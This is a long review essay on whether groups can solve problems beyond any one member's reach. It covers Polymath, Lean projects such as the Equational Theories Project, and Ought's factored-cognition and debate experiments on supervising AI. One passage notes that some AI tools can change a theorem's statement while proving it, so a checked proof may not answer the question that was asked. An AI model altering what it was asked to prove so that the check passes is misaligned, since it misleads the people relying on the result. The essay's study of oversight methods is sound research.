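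The group started in January 2010 and had stopped by the end of 2012 without an answer. In September 2015, Tao, who had taken part, proved that no sequence keeps all the totals within a limit. The group had reduced the problem to random sequences with a multiplicative pattern, in which the sixth term, for example, is the product of the second and the third. In *Dream Teams*, Browne describes Tao's proof as a combination of Tao's own work and arguments from the project.

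In Lorge and Solomon's terms, the group completed the first stage but could not finish the problem in 2012. Tao used its work to complete the second stage in 2015. Nobody can say whether he would have completed the first stage himself if the group had not.

### Sixteen projects

The Polymath wiki lists 16 numbered projects, which differ so much in their aims that any count of successes involves some judgement.

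| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Reached the main aim | 1, 8, 14, 15 |
| Produced a partial result, or ideas that somebody used later | 4, 5, 7 |
| No result listed on the wiki | 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 16 |

Polymath14, on ways of measuring size in abstract groups, took only five days. Polymath15 lowered the known upper bound on a constant connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about primes. Polymath4 aimed to find large primes faster without relying on chance, but it produced a modest partial result and did not beat the best existing method. Polymath7, on a conjecture about how heat spreads in a triangle, stalled, but another mathematician used some of its ideas with permission.

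The last row may overcount failures, because the wiki is incomplete. It gives no outcome for Polymath15 either, although that project led to a publication. By 2022, six of the 16 projects had led to peer-reviewed papers.

Polymath1, 8 and 15 started from a result that somebody had already proved, and found a better proof or a better numerical bound. None of the five projects that aimed to settle a well-known conjecture (3, 5, 7, 11 and 12) did so. In 2010, Tao told Scientific American that famous conjectures may not suit the method, because experts already know all the dead ends. But nearly everyone who works on a famous conjecture alone also fails, so these five failures don't show that groups do worse than individuals.

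Tao also organised four *mini-polymath* projects, each on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Participants solved all four, each within 48 hours. Students are expected to solve these problems alone in an examination, so some participants could very likely have done so too. These successes therefore provide no evidence that groups can solve problems their ablest member could not.

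### Who did the work?

Gowers had hoped for a massive collaboration, but he said the number of contributors to Polymath1 "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American reports that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. They included Gowers and Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The wiki counts 23 contributors because it includes anyone who made even one notable contribution.

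Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, also found that a small number of people did much of the work in Polymath1. The same was true of later projects. The most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the comments in Polymath1, 5, 8 and 15, and the most active fifth wrote that share in Polymath4.

Counting comments may understate what the others contributed. Niki Kittur told Browne that mathematicians' standing in the field had very little to do with how influential their comments were, and that some of the most influential comments came from teachers and amateurs. Researchers have also looked for new ideas in the comments, counting a comment as innovative if its mathematical terms had been rare in earlier comments and became common in later ones. In Polymath1, 4 and 8, the most active people wrote more than their share of the innovative comments, while in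 Polymath5 the occasional contributors did. But a new term can catch on without helping to solve the problem, and Polymath5 ended without a solution.

Participants also commented more, on average, when more of them were active. When twice as many people were active, there were about 2.75 times as many comments. People may have inspired one another, or a promising idea may have attracted more people to the blog and given everyone more to say.

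*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, a 2016 paper by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues at Cornell University, found that activity was concentrated among fewer people in the research projects than in the olympiad ones. Many of the same people took part in both, so the difference probably has something to do with the problems. The harder a problem is, the fewer people can contribute to it, and the less a large group can gain from its size.

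Someone also has to notice which comments are worth following up. Kloumann and colleagues tested whether graduate students in applied mathematics could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did only about as well as a computer program that relied on features such as wording. The program did better than chance, but it was much less accurate at this than at telling research comments from olympiad ones. So recognizing which unfinished idea will lead to a proof is much harder than checking a finished proof, which anyone with the right training can do.

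In Polymath1, participants relied heavily on Gowers and Tao to judge ideas. Barany describes how their running assessments shaped the direction of the research especially strongly. In Polymath8, participants could often judge an idea by whether it lowered the bound. The many-stage calculation for letters-to-numbers problems assumed that groups could judge each step in this way.

### Could one of them have done it alone?

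The Polymath projects had no control group. To test for a strong group advantage, Gowers would have needed a nominal group, meaning equally able mathematicians working separately on the same problem. Cranshaw and Kittur's study described one successful project and did not compare it with mathematicians working alone. It therefore does not support Aron's (2011) claim, in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, that it showed a large collaboration to be just as effective as a brilliant loner.

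Gowers and Tao were also exceptionally able. If either could have found the Polymath1 proof alone with enough time, the group's answer was within its best member's ability. Gowers thought the problem was hard, but he might still have solved it after another year or two of trying.

The organisers also chose problems that they thought would suit the method, which makes the successes a poor guide to how groups would do on others. Sutherland lists four things that made Polymath8 a particularly good candidate:

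1. The problem was famous, so it was easy to recruit people.
2. The bound measured progress at every step.
3. The problem split into parts that people could work on separately.
4. The project had a very capable leader who could see the whole picture.

The third condition is notable because Gowers had originally asked about problems that do not split naturally into separate tasks. Polymath1 is better evidence on his question than Polymath8 because its participants did not plan to divide the work into independent tasks.

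Tao puts the number of active participants in Polymath8 at a dozen or two. Even if all of them had worked full time for the three months it took to reach 4,680, their work would add up to roughly three to six years for one person. Some mathematicians do spend that long on a problem. Andrew Wiles worked alone for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Prospect's *go figure*.

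To prove the result alone, one person would have had to learn everything the others knew. Tao, one of the most versatile mathematicians alive, had to study several unfamiliar areas during Polymath8 and left most of the heavy computing to others. Doing their parts as well would probably have taken him much longer. But he learned what he needed, so these gaps did not put the result permanently beyond his reach.

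The participants mostly claim that the group made the work faster and brought more people into it, not that it proved what none of them could have proved alone. A few days into Polymath1, Gowers wrote that "this process is to normal research as driving is to pushing a car". In the Polymath8 retrospective, Sutherland writes that the format enables collaborations that would otherwise be very unlikely. Kowalski thought the project felt more like an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join than like the mass effort Gowers had imagined. He also agreed with another mathematician that, without Polymath8, many small improvements to Zhang's work would have appeared much more slowly, if at all.

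Philippe Michel, a professor in Lausanne, gives the most specific account of what would have happened without Polymath8. He and three colleagues, Kowalski among them, had already found by themselves a better way to handle one of Zhang's estimates. He thinks it highly probable that without the project they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement and would most likely have forgotten it. Polymath8 gave them a reason to share it and let others use it at once.

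That benefit of working in a group may explain a good deal of Polymath8's success. But collecting steps that members have already found is different from helping them find steps they couldn't have found alone. Pace Nielsen's objection and the final reductions in the bound look more like discoveries that came out of the discussion. Even there, the record shows only that nobody had found them earlier, and the participants had been working on the problem for less than a year.

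### Why so few mathematicians took it up

Gowers told Browne that small contributions to large projects don't help a mathematician's career. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have a permanent post, knew that a tenure committee might not count his work on Polymath8. Maynard had the same worry about hiring committees, but felt that the project was close enough to his earlier result to be worth the risk. The participants had wanted to publish their retrospective under the group's pseudonym, but the journal insisted on their real names.

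The work also took far more time than most people expected. Sutherland spent most of a summer on it, and Tao spent several months and shelved another project. Kowalski found it hard to follow a free-for-all discussion closely for more than a few days.

Participants' mistakes were also public. Gergely Harcos, a mathematician in Budapest, posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false. He did not regret it, but Gil Kalai, who took part in the projects, told Browne that putting half-baked ideas in front of the world doesn't suit everybody. Maynard suspects he contributed more freely because he had not realised how many people were reading. Kloumann and colleagues add that the rule of posting quickly may have made the collaboration less natural, since mathematicians often need long periods to think alone.

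Gowers says it is hard to attract participants without a well-known host, which limits how many projects can run. Barany likewise found that the success of later projects depended on keeping enough people involved. Nielsen, in *On scaling up the Polymath project*, was more hopeful. He suggested that Polymath1 stayed small partly because it succeeded so quickly, since open-source software projects usually take much longer to build a community. But later projects ran for months or years without becoming anything like the mass collaboration Gowers had imagined.

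Some mathematicians have since built collaborations in which a computer, rather than a few experts, checks each contribution. The blog format is also used in education. In 2016, Polymath inspired MIT's PRIMES programme and the online school Art of Problem Solving to start CrowdMath, which gives participants a few unsolved but approachable problems each year. *CrowdMath* (2026) turns the discussions into a dataset with labels for posts that start a line of argument, make progress, complete a proof or contain a serious error. Researchers could use these labels to find out how often a finished proof depended on steps from several people, but they would still need to test whether any of those people could have found the other steps alone.

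## What changed when computers could check each mathematician's contribution?

In the Polymath projects, a few experts had to check what everyone else posted, and they had more mistakes to catch as more people joined. According to *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026), Tao came to think that open collaboration needed computers to do the checking. Software for this existed in the 2010s, but using it usually took far more effort than it was worth. By 2024 it was good enough for more than fifty people, many of them strangers to one another, to work together on 22 million questions in algebra.

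### What a proof assistant checks

The projects described here used Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks proofs written as computer code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A contributor can therefore be a professor, an amateur or another program, and nobody has to trust or even understand the contribution before using it. This removes a condition that Laughlin and Ellis placed on demonstrability, that the listeners know enough to recognize a correct solution.

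Writing proofs in this form is slow. Tao began learning Lean in October 2023 and took nearly a month to translate a ten-page proof of his own into it. He translated the hard steps easily but had trouble with the obvious ones. For example, he had to find a lemma, or minor result, in Lean's library to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

Lean also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, warn that a verified proof of a badly written statement is worthless, and that only human readers can catch such mistakes. They had made similar mistakes with other software, where they put "for all" in the wrong place and got false proofs of a result that is still open.

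### Dividing up a known proof

Contributors also need to know what to work on. Lean projects usually have a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical language that splits a proof into lemmas and lists which earlier lemmas and definitions each one uses. If lemma 9 depends on lemmas 4 and 7, one person can assume those two and prove it while others are still working on them. Blueprint software draws the dependencies as a graph and colours in the finished parts.

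The lemmas can be very small. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a blueprint of 179 lemmas for a theorem in harmonic analysis. The project's organisers wanted someone outside that field to be able to follow any lemma by reading only its proof and the items it referred to.

Tao tried this method on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had just proved with Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. It concerns the sums you get by adding pairs of numbers from a set. Ten unrelated numbers form 45 pairs and usually give about that many different sums, but the numbers from 1 to 10 give only 17, because many pairs have the same sum (1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 are all 7). The theorem makes precise the idea that a set with few different sums must have a regular structure.

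The four posted their proof on 9 November 2023, and four days later Tao invited volunteers to *formalise* it, which means rewriting it in Lean. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student in Stockholm, set up a blueprint with 13 sections within a day. Tao cut the proof into lemmas of about five lines, compared with perhaps 20 in an ordinary paper. On 22 November he listed 22 unfinished lemmas for people to claim. Six days later he had more volunteers than work, and somebody finished a small extra task in 46 minutes. In *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023), the four thank the volunteers for completing the work in three weeks, before the paper had been submitted to a journal.

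Tao described the result as "decoupling". People could prove a lemma without fully understanding the proof it belonged to, and mathematicians who understood the whole proof could improve the blueprint without knowing how Lean works. Gowers, Green and Manners had not wanted to spend time learning Lean, and Tao wrote little of the code.

Tao found this encouraging, because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert programmers. Johan Commelin, a mathematician at Utrecht University, replied that Tao had received so much help because the project was so prominent. He added that it was unclear how young mathematicians would get credit for such work when they applied for jobs.

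This is close to factored cognition, since most contributors could work on one small part. But Tao could divide the proof so finely because he already had it. The volunteers confirmed that the theorem was true without having to discover why.

### Twenty-two million questions

In September 2024, Tao started the Equational Theories Project to find new results in the same way. The project studied operations, written ◇, that combine two things into one, as addition does. An *equational law* is an equation that must hold whatever values the letters take. For example, the law x ◇ y = y ◇ x holds for addition but not for subtraction.

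One law *implies* another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. Weber and Tsyrklevich (2025), in *Equational Theories Project*, give a simple example with these two laws:

- Law A: x = x ◇ y
- Law B: x = x ◇ x

Law A implies law B, because A holds for every y, and when y is x it becomes B. One counterexample is enough to show that B does not imply A. Let x ◇ y mean the larger of x and y. The larger of x and x is always x, so law B holds. But the larger of 0 and 1 is 1, not 0, so law A fails.

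There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 questions. Many answers follow from others, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The participants needed to prove in Lean that 10,657 implications were true and 586,925 were false. Other programs worked out the rest from these.

The participants divided the work through a public website:

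1. An organiser posted a task, often after a discussion in the project's chat forum.
2. A contributor claimed it, and software prevented anybody else from claiming it at the same time.
3. The contributor submitted a proof in Lean.
4. The software checked the proof, and a person reviewed it before adding it to the project.

Contributors could choose a few implications and one technique without learning what the others were doing, but the organisers still had to keep track of the whole project. They reviewed definitions, helped people who were stuck and kept the software running. Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers' role to that of the senior scientists on a large experiment. The project had too few organisers at first, and the group built a piece of theory before realising that Lean's library already had it.

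### What computers settled and what they left

| Stage | Date | Days from the start |
|---|---|---|
| All true implications proved in Lean | 4 October 2024 | 9 |
| All but 362 implications settled | 16 October 2024 | 21 |
| Informal arguments found for all false implications | 21 November 2024 | 57 |
| Everything checked in Lean | 14 April 2025 | 201 |

About 37 per cent of the implications were true. People proved very few of these by hand. Computers proved about 15,000 using simple substitutions, and about four million others followed from those. *Automated theorem provers*, programs that search for proofs by themselves, found enough proofs to cover the rest. These programs can contain errors, so participants converted their output into Lean proofs.

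A computer could find counterexamples to most of the false implications by trying every possible operation on a set of up to four elements. Checking these operations, about 4.3 billion in all, took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 operations refuted between 96 and 99 per cent of the false implications (the paper's counts are slightly inconsistent).

This method becomes impractical at five elements, where there are about 300 million billion operations. Somebody had to suggest which ones to check, because at the same speed one processor would need over a million years to check them all, or several thousand if it skipped operations that are copies of one another.

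One good suggestion was to try operations of the form ax + by, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. With remainders from division by 11, there are only 121 choices of a and b. One of them, x + 7y, obeys the law

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

But x ◇ x is then 8x, so this law doesn't imply x = x ◇ x. Once somebody had the idea, a computer could test thousands of such operations.

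Other counterexamples had to be infinite. One method builds them step by step. It starts with a few values of the operation that break the second law, then fills in missing values using rules meant to preserve the first. If two rules give different values, somebody adds another rule and tries again. Provers could test a proposed rule and sometimes find one, but the participants couldn't automate what they call the "inspired" choices. People checking these arguments by hand often missed special cases, and the provers and Lean found the gaps, some of which required major changes. So automatic checking helped people find new proofs as well as confirm finished ones.

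Perhaps two dozen of the false implications, about one in a million of all the questions, needed a construction of their own. In the hardest, participants had to show that

x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)

does not imply

x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x))

They combined several earlier methods, first deciding how the operation should act on elements of the form y ◇ y and then extending it to the others. The Lean proof is more than 4,000 lines long and has several contributors. In March 2025, four months after the group had worked out an informal argument, Tao split the remaining work into steps for people to claim (*Crowdsourcing the proof of 1729 != 817*, 2025). As with the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, he could do this because the outline of the proof already existed.

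Bolan and colleagues say they could not prepare a blueprint for the whole project in advance, because they had no proofs to base one on. They could divide the project from the start only because it consisted of millions of separate questions.

Not every clever construction was necessary. Participants were inexperienced with the search software, and when their searches failed to find a counterexample to one implication, they used theory to build one with 232 elements. The smallest counterexamples have only 15 elements, and better search settings later made it feasible to search for one that size.

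### More work or harder problems?

At one minute per question and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 184 years to answer all 22 million questions. But computers did most of this work, so that figure is weaker evidence than it may seem that people together can do more than one person could in a lifetime. Bolan and colleagues report that one prover, with its default settings, can find everything a law implies in at most a second, except for four laws that take somewhat longer. At that speed, one person using the prover could prove nearly all the true implications in under 80 minutes.

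The group added a variety of methods, none of which covered everything. For example, a later contributor brought in a theory that the first participants hadn't known. One person might have learned all the methods, but nobody tested how long that would take. Working alone, Tao needed almost a month for his first ten pages in Lean.

The two dozen hardest cases are more relevant to whether a group can solve problems too hard for any one member. Several people contributed to the hardest proof, but one of them might have been able to find it alone. The group still doesn't know whether one particular law implies another when the operation acts on a finite set, despite what Bolan and colleagues call extensive efforts.

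The participants' accounts mostly support the claim about the amount of work. Bolan and colleagues credit the project's success partly to a measurable goal, problems at every level of difficulty, and the fact that contributors didn't need advanced mathematics. They conclude that the group turned "partial and fallible contributions" into a complete and verified answer. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, recommends broad collaboration for problems that "may not be as deep" as the ones small groups of professionals traditionally work on.

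The discovery of the Freiman–Ruzsa proof fits that division. Gowers, Green and Tao had made progress on the conjecture in the early 2000s and then got stuck. In 2023 Tao, Green and Manners returned to it and realised that they could combine techniques Manners had developed from probability theory with Gowers's earlier ideas. This proof is the best candidate here for a result that none of the four could have reached alone, and they found it by working in the usual way. One of them might still have learned the missing techniques and finished the proof later, though.

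### AI systems as contributors

When the Equational Theories Project began, some participants hoped that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would write many of the proofs. Older automated provers were much more effective. The participants used language models mainly to write code for displaying results and to complete lines of Lean. In one case, ChatGPT generated a set of rewriting rules that, once participants had verified it, settled every implication from one law. On most of the difficult cases, the models produced no useful ideas that people hadn't already proposed.

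Participants also trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another. After training on 1 per cent of the answers, it was right 99.3 per cent of the time. Its predictions weren't proofs, and about 150,000 of them would be wrong across the whole project, but people could use them to decide which answer to try to prove first.

AI systems have since taken on more of the work. The blog post *Using Claude, ChatGPT to Formalise A Theorem About Magmas in Lean* (2025) describes how Tao used both systems to formalise one of the project's implications. Every known proof of that implication had come from a computer search, and participants had rewritten one so that people could follow it. The Lean proof therefore combined the work of an automated prover, the people who made its reasoning readable, and the AI systems that helped write the code.

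By March 2026, Tao was writing that frontier AI systems could settle many of the project's problems with some effort. Cheaper models got about 50 per cent right, no better than guessing, but reached 55 to 60 per cent when given a good page of advice. He and the mathematician Damek Davis launched a competition to write the best such page, so contestants now teach a machine to solve the problems instead of solving them themselves. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of finished, formalised mathematics, including the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, that AI systems also maintain.

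Hartnett describes Tao's plan for larger collaborations. AI systems would solve the easiest of thousands of small problems, Lean would check their answers, and mathematicians would take on the rest. This is possible because Lean can check a proof regardless of where it came from, which also means that a proof that passes is no evidence that a person thought of it. Some AI tools can change the statement of a theorem while working on its proof, so somebody still has to read the statement they actually proved.

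A companion document to the paper by Bolan and colleagues lists what each of the 34 authors contributed. Such a list can separate one person's work from another's, but it can't show which ideas came from an AI system unless the contributors say so. Even a perfect record wouldn't show how much working as a group mattered. To find out, researchers would have to compare the group with one able mathematician who had the same provers and AI systems and unlimited time. Since those systems can now answer many of the questions on their own, a group that repeated the project today might succeed without its members adding anything to one another's work.

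Some mathematicians want people to keep formalising proofs themselves. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues that formalising should be a way to understand every step of a proof, and that mathematics will be better off if people "pick up Lean and make it their own".

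## Can people solve a problem when each sees only a small part of it?

In nearly all the studies so far, everyone knew what the whole problem was. Interviewers with a hidden profile lacked some facts, but all knew they had to choose between two applicants. A volunteer who proved one lemma in Lean could read the rest of the blueprint at any time. Amplification is harder for people because each worker gets only a few minutes and one sub-question, and may not know that the answer will help with a problem in physics.

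The limits on what each person does or sees come from how supporters hope to use amplification. They want to train a machine to imitate what a person does in a short time, and then let that person delegate to many copies of it. Researchers can collect thousands of examples of ten minutes' work, but not of ten years' work. The pieces therefore have to be small, and whoever splits the problem has to put everything a worker needs into the sub-question. A fair test also needs these limits because a group could otherwise match one person by letting one member do all the work.

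### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber ran such a test for Ought from September to November 2018, with help from the AI researcher Owain Evans. They published an account on the forum LessWrong in July 2020. The players were volunteer programmers, and the problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program.

The first player received a problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, a second player took over the notes and the code, and so on until somebody computed the right answer. The website could confirm an answer immediately, so the players didn't have to argue about whether it was right.

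One simple Project Euler problem asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, but for 100 there are more than 190 million, so nobody can list them. A player might spend ten minutes finding the following rule, where W(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to write *n* using numbers no larger than *k*:

W(*n*, *k*) = W(*n*, *k* − 1) + W(*n* − *k*, *k*)

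The first term counts the sums that don't use *k*. The second counts those that do, because taking one *k* away from such a sum leaves a sum for *n* − *k*. With a few starting values, the next player could turn this rule into a program and compute the answer, W(100, 99), without having seen the original question. Factored cognition depends on handovers like this one, but somebody first has to find a rule that others can use without knowing the rest of the problem.

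Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of their problems. In the relay, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

This failure is less clear than it sounds, because 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each, and 15 of the problems got five turns or fewer. Players had to spend part of every turn reading, so many attempts ended before anyone could reasonably expect an answer. Goldhaber and Evans therefore warn that solo and relay times can't be directly compared. They didn't rigorously compare the two approaches, so they conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) adds that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, which makes it harder to blame the relay for the failures.

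The longest chain had 41 players, who spent a total of almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. A program that counts numbers with both properties has to keep track of which digits each number contains. One line of the players' code marked the first digit as missing, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped.

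A program with that mistake wouldn't count 9876543210, because its only 9 comes first. That is the only ten-digit number of this kind, so a player who tried the program on ten-digit numbers would have got 0 instead of 1. But players who had just spent several minutes reading other people's code had little time left to think of such a test.

Other chains did better. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns by building on one another's work, and 13 attempts at another problem produced an answer off by only 0.00000001.

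Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. One player recalled a problem for which the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could feasibly do in ten minutes. On other problems, the same player found ten pages of notes on what people had tried, and sometimes needed the whole turn to read them. Players began to label their notes so that later players could skip some of them, and a few spent their turns tidying the document. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to work this way, because they had to stop trying to get as far as possible by themselves.

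Even if the players had solved all 40 problems, the relay would not have shown that a group can solve problems none of its members could solve alone. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a capable player working alone could have solved each one in at most an hour and a half. Success would have shown only that many short turns can replace one long one, which is a weaker claim, though amplification depends on it too.

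### Questions that branch

Relay players could see everything earlier players had left, but Ought's web app Mosaic showed people less. A person who received a question could answer it or split it into sub-questions, which went to other people who saw only those sub-questions. Their answers then went back to the person who had split the question.

Some questions are easy to split among several people. To estimate how many cells a frog has, for example, one person can estimate the volume of the frog, another can estimate the volume of a cell, and a third can divide the first number by the second. Questions about a text are harder to split, because the meaning of a sentence often depends on the sentences around it.

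In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, each with 7 to 10 people from AI research organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer such a question, but groups using Mosaic needed at least one or two hours. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted.

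Splitting a question up took roughly ten times as long as answering it alone, and even more person-hours if several people worked on it at once. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It called the prospects for factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and said the trials had probably not yet reached the hardest part.

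The trials made Ought more optimistic about limiting how many characters people could read and write than about limiting their time, because the 90-second limit had made them frantic. Ought also added "oracles", people with full information and no time limit, to answer the sub-questions that the researchers expected to learn least from. Oracles make it possible to finish a tree of sub-questions, but success with their help doesn't show that limited workers could solve the problem alone.

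In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to checking them in pieces. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or machines can already produce good answers, a supervisor only needs a way to tell which to trust.

The new trials worked like this:

1. A judge received a question about a long text, such as what a critic thought of a music album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review.
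2. Two experts who had read all of it gave different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge.
3. The judge could ask the experts up to six further questions. Neither could lie about what the text said when quoting it.
4. Both experts answered each further question, and a different judge decided which answer was honest, by the same procedure.

The number of questions grows quickly under these rules. If every judge asks six sub-questions, there are 42 after two levels and 258 after three. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on one tree for more than two months. They completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions but never decided the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed to explore only one path through the tree.

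By late 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. It had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but most of their strategies suited only this game. It concluded that a few people would have to spend concentrated time developing strategies. This is awkward for an approach based on many small contributions, though it would still be useful to work out a procedure once and have thousands of people follow it.

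### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment was simpler and produced results it could count. Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020).

An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true. At depth one, the argument consisted of quotations from the review. At depth two, the expert broke the claim into subclaims and supported each with quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine the argument.

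Each judge saw a single step of an argument, such as one subclaim and the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the step was to be true. At least four people judged every step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. To turn the estimates into verdicts, Ought had to decide how much weight to give the most sceptical judges and how high an estimate a step needed to pass. For each depth, the table shows the results at the settings that worked best while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

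| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations (depth one) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument (depth two) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Seeing part of an argument seems to have helped. But rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, and Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth two, the best setting meant that a claim was rejected if almost any single judge gave a step less than a 23 per cent chance of being right. With a more moderate setting, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

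The results depended so much on the settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, so most steps had an average estimate above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

Some mistakes came from seeing too little. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one was a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character rebuttal. In 8 of the 9 false claims that judges accepted, they had failed to notice that an important piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to notice without seeing the rest of the text.

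Amplification relies on adding more levels, and here the second level made no clear difference. Depth-two judges did slightly better, but some also had more text to read. Ought hoped that arguments of depth five would eventually work for a wider range of claims. If every claim rests on three others, a depth-five argument has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. Assuming that steps pass or fail independently, each would have to pass 99.4 per cent of the time for a true claim to pass all of them half the time. In the experiment, 10 of 24 true claims passed about four steps each, or roughly 81 per cent per step.

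Smaller steps should be easier to judge, so that figure might rise in a deeper tree. A less strict rule for combining judgements could also help. But the calculation shows how much more reliable each step would have to become. Other weaknesses Ought lists are that its own employees made the claims and built the arguments, and that some participants judged several steps of the same argument.

The experts had also read the whole review, so they knew the answer before they divided the argument, as Tao did when he divided the Freiman–Ruzsa proof. The judges might confirm what someone with the full text already knew, which may be enough for supervision, but they weren't discovering anything. Ought's list of its work on factored cognition includes no human experiment on deeper arguments between this experiment and a 2022 tutorial on writing programs that combine language models.

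### Fixed plans and changing ones

Companies that hire people over the internet for small tasks have more experience of splitting up work than Ought had. They typically use a *workflow*, a plan that sets out in advance who does what and in what order. People following workflows have successfully transcribed speech, corrected text and sorted photographs of galaxies.

A plan can save a lot of work even on larger tasks. In an experiment at Stanford, 22 freelance designers and programmers formed six teams, each of which had to turn a sketch into a working app for planning parties. Three teams followed a detailed workflow and three planned the work themselves. All six finished, but the teams with a workflow needed 13 hours of labour on average and the others almost 24. Every team with a workflow needed less labour than every team without one, but with only three teams on each side, that would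 happen by chance one time in 20.

The experimenters could write that workflow because designers already know the usual steps from a sketch to an app. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) describe trying fixed workflows on more open-ended projects. Their pilot teams kept failing because nobody could work out all the steps in advance. They then organised freelancers into teams with leaders. Workers could propose changes to the plan, including new tasks and roles, and someone above them reviewed each proposal. Three such organisations completed complex projects. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) likewise argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that workflows constrain complex work.

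This evidence counts against fixed plans more than against amplification. In a Mosaic tree, nobody has to plan all the steps beforehand, because each person decides how to split a question when they receive it and can ask more questions after seeing the answers. However, Valentine and colleagues also point out that workers who change a plan without enough context often make changes that are inconsistent or don't make sense, and this problem does apply to amplification. The new organisations dealt with it by passing information up to a leader who could see the whole project, but in amplification nobody knows that much.

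Strangers are also at a disadvantage, as the relay players found when they inherited one another's bugs. Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) report that, in a field experiment, crowd teams whose members knew one another did twice as well as teams of strangers. They argue that complex goals need teams that collaborate. A system that assigns each question to whoever is free loses the benefit of familiarity.

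### Wentworth's argument from ordinary companies

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody should have expected the relay to work. He called his essay a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinion was less harsh, but the argument has been influential enough to deserve an answer.

He compared amplification to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone has a few minutes and passes the rest of the work down to subordinates. He argued that companies already have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, yet anyone who has worked in one knows how badly they do it. For instance, he expected a contract drafted by a business owner and a lawyer together to be worse than one drafted by a business owner who also knows the law, because the lawyer doesn't fully understand what the owner wants and the owner doesn't know what to ask for.

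Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as assembly-line manufacturing. But amplification has to split almost any problem, and then split the parts again. A single part that people can't divide may spoil the whole answer.

One commenter who had designed hardware made a similar point. He wrote that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone. They do it by constantly explaining things to one another, until each understands much of what the others know. For example, a problem with a laser may turn out to need a different algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will see that. He argued that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each couldn't do this. He thought groups had a strong advantage, but that it came from the shared context that factored cognition takes away.

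Wentworth's account of the relay itself is less convincing. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If the four successes happened this way, collaboration contributed nothing to them. Wentworth said this basically matched the published results, but Goldhaber and Evans describe players who built on earlier work, as in Prize Strings.

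Companies are also an imperfect guide, because they can usually let colleagues talk and so have little reason to find out what people could achieve without talking. Their experience shows that sharing context is cheaper than working without it. Supporters of amplification could accept that and reply that machines may one day supply very large amounts of cheap labour.

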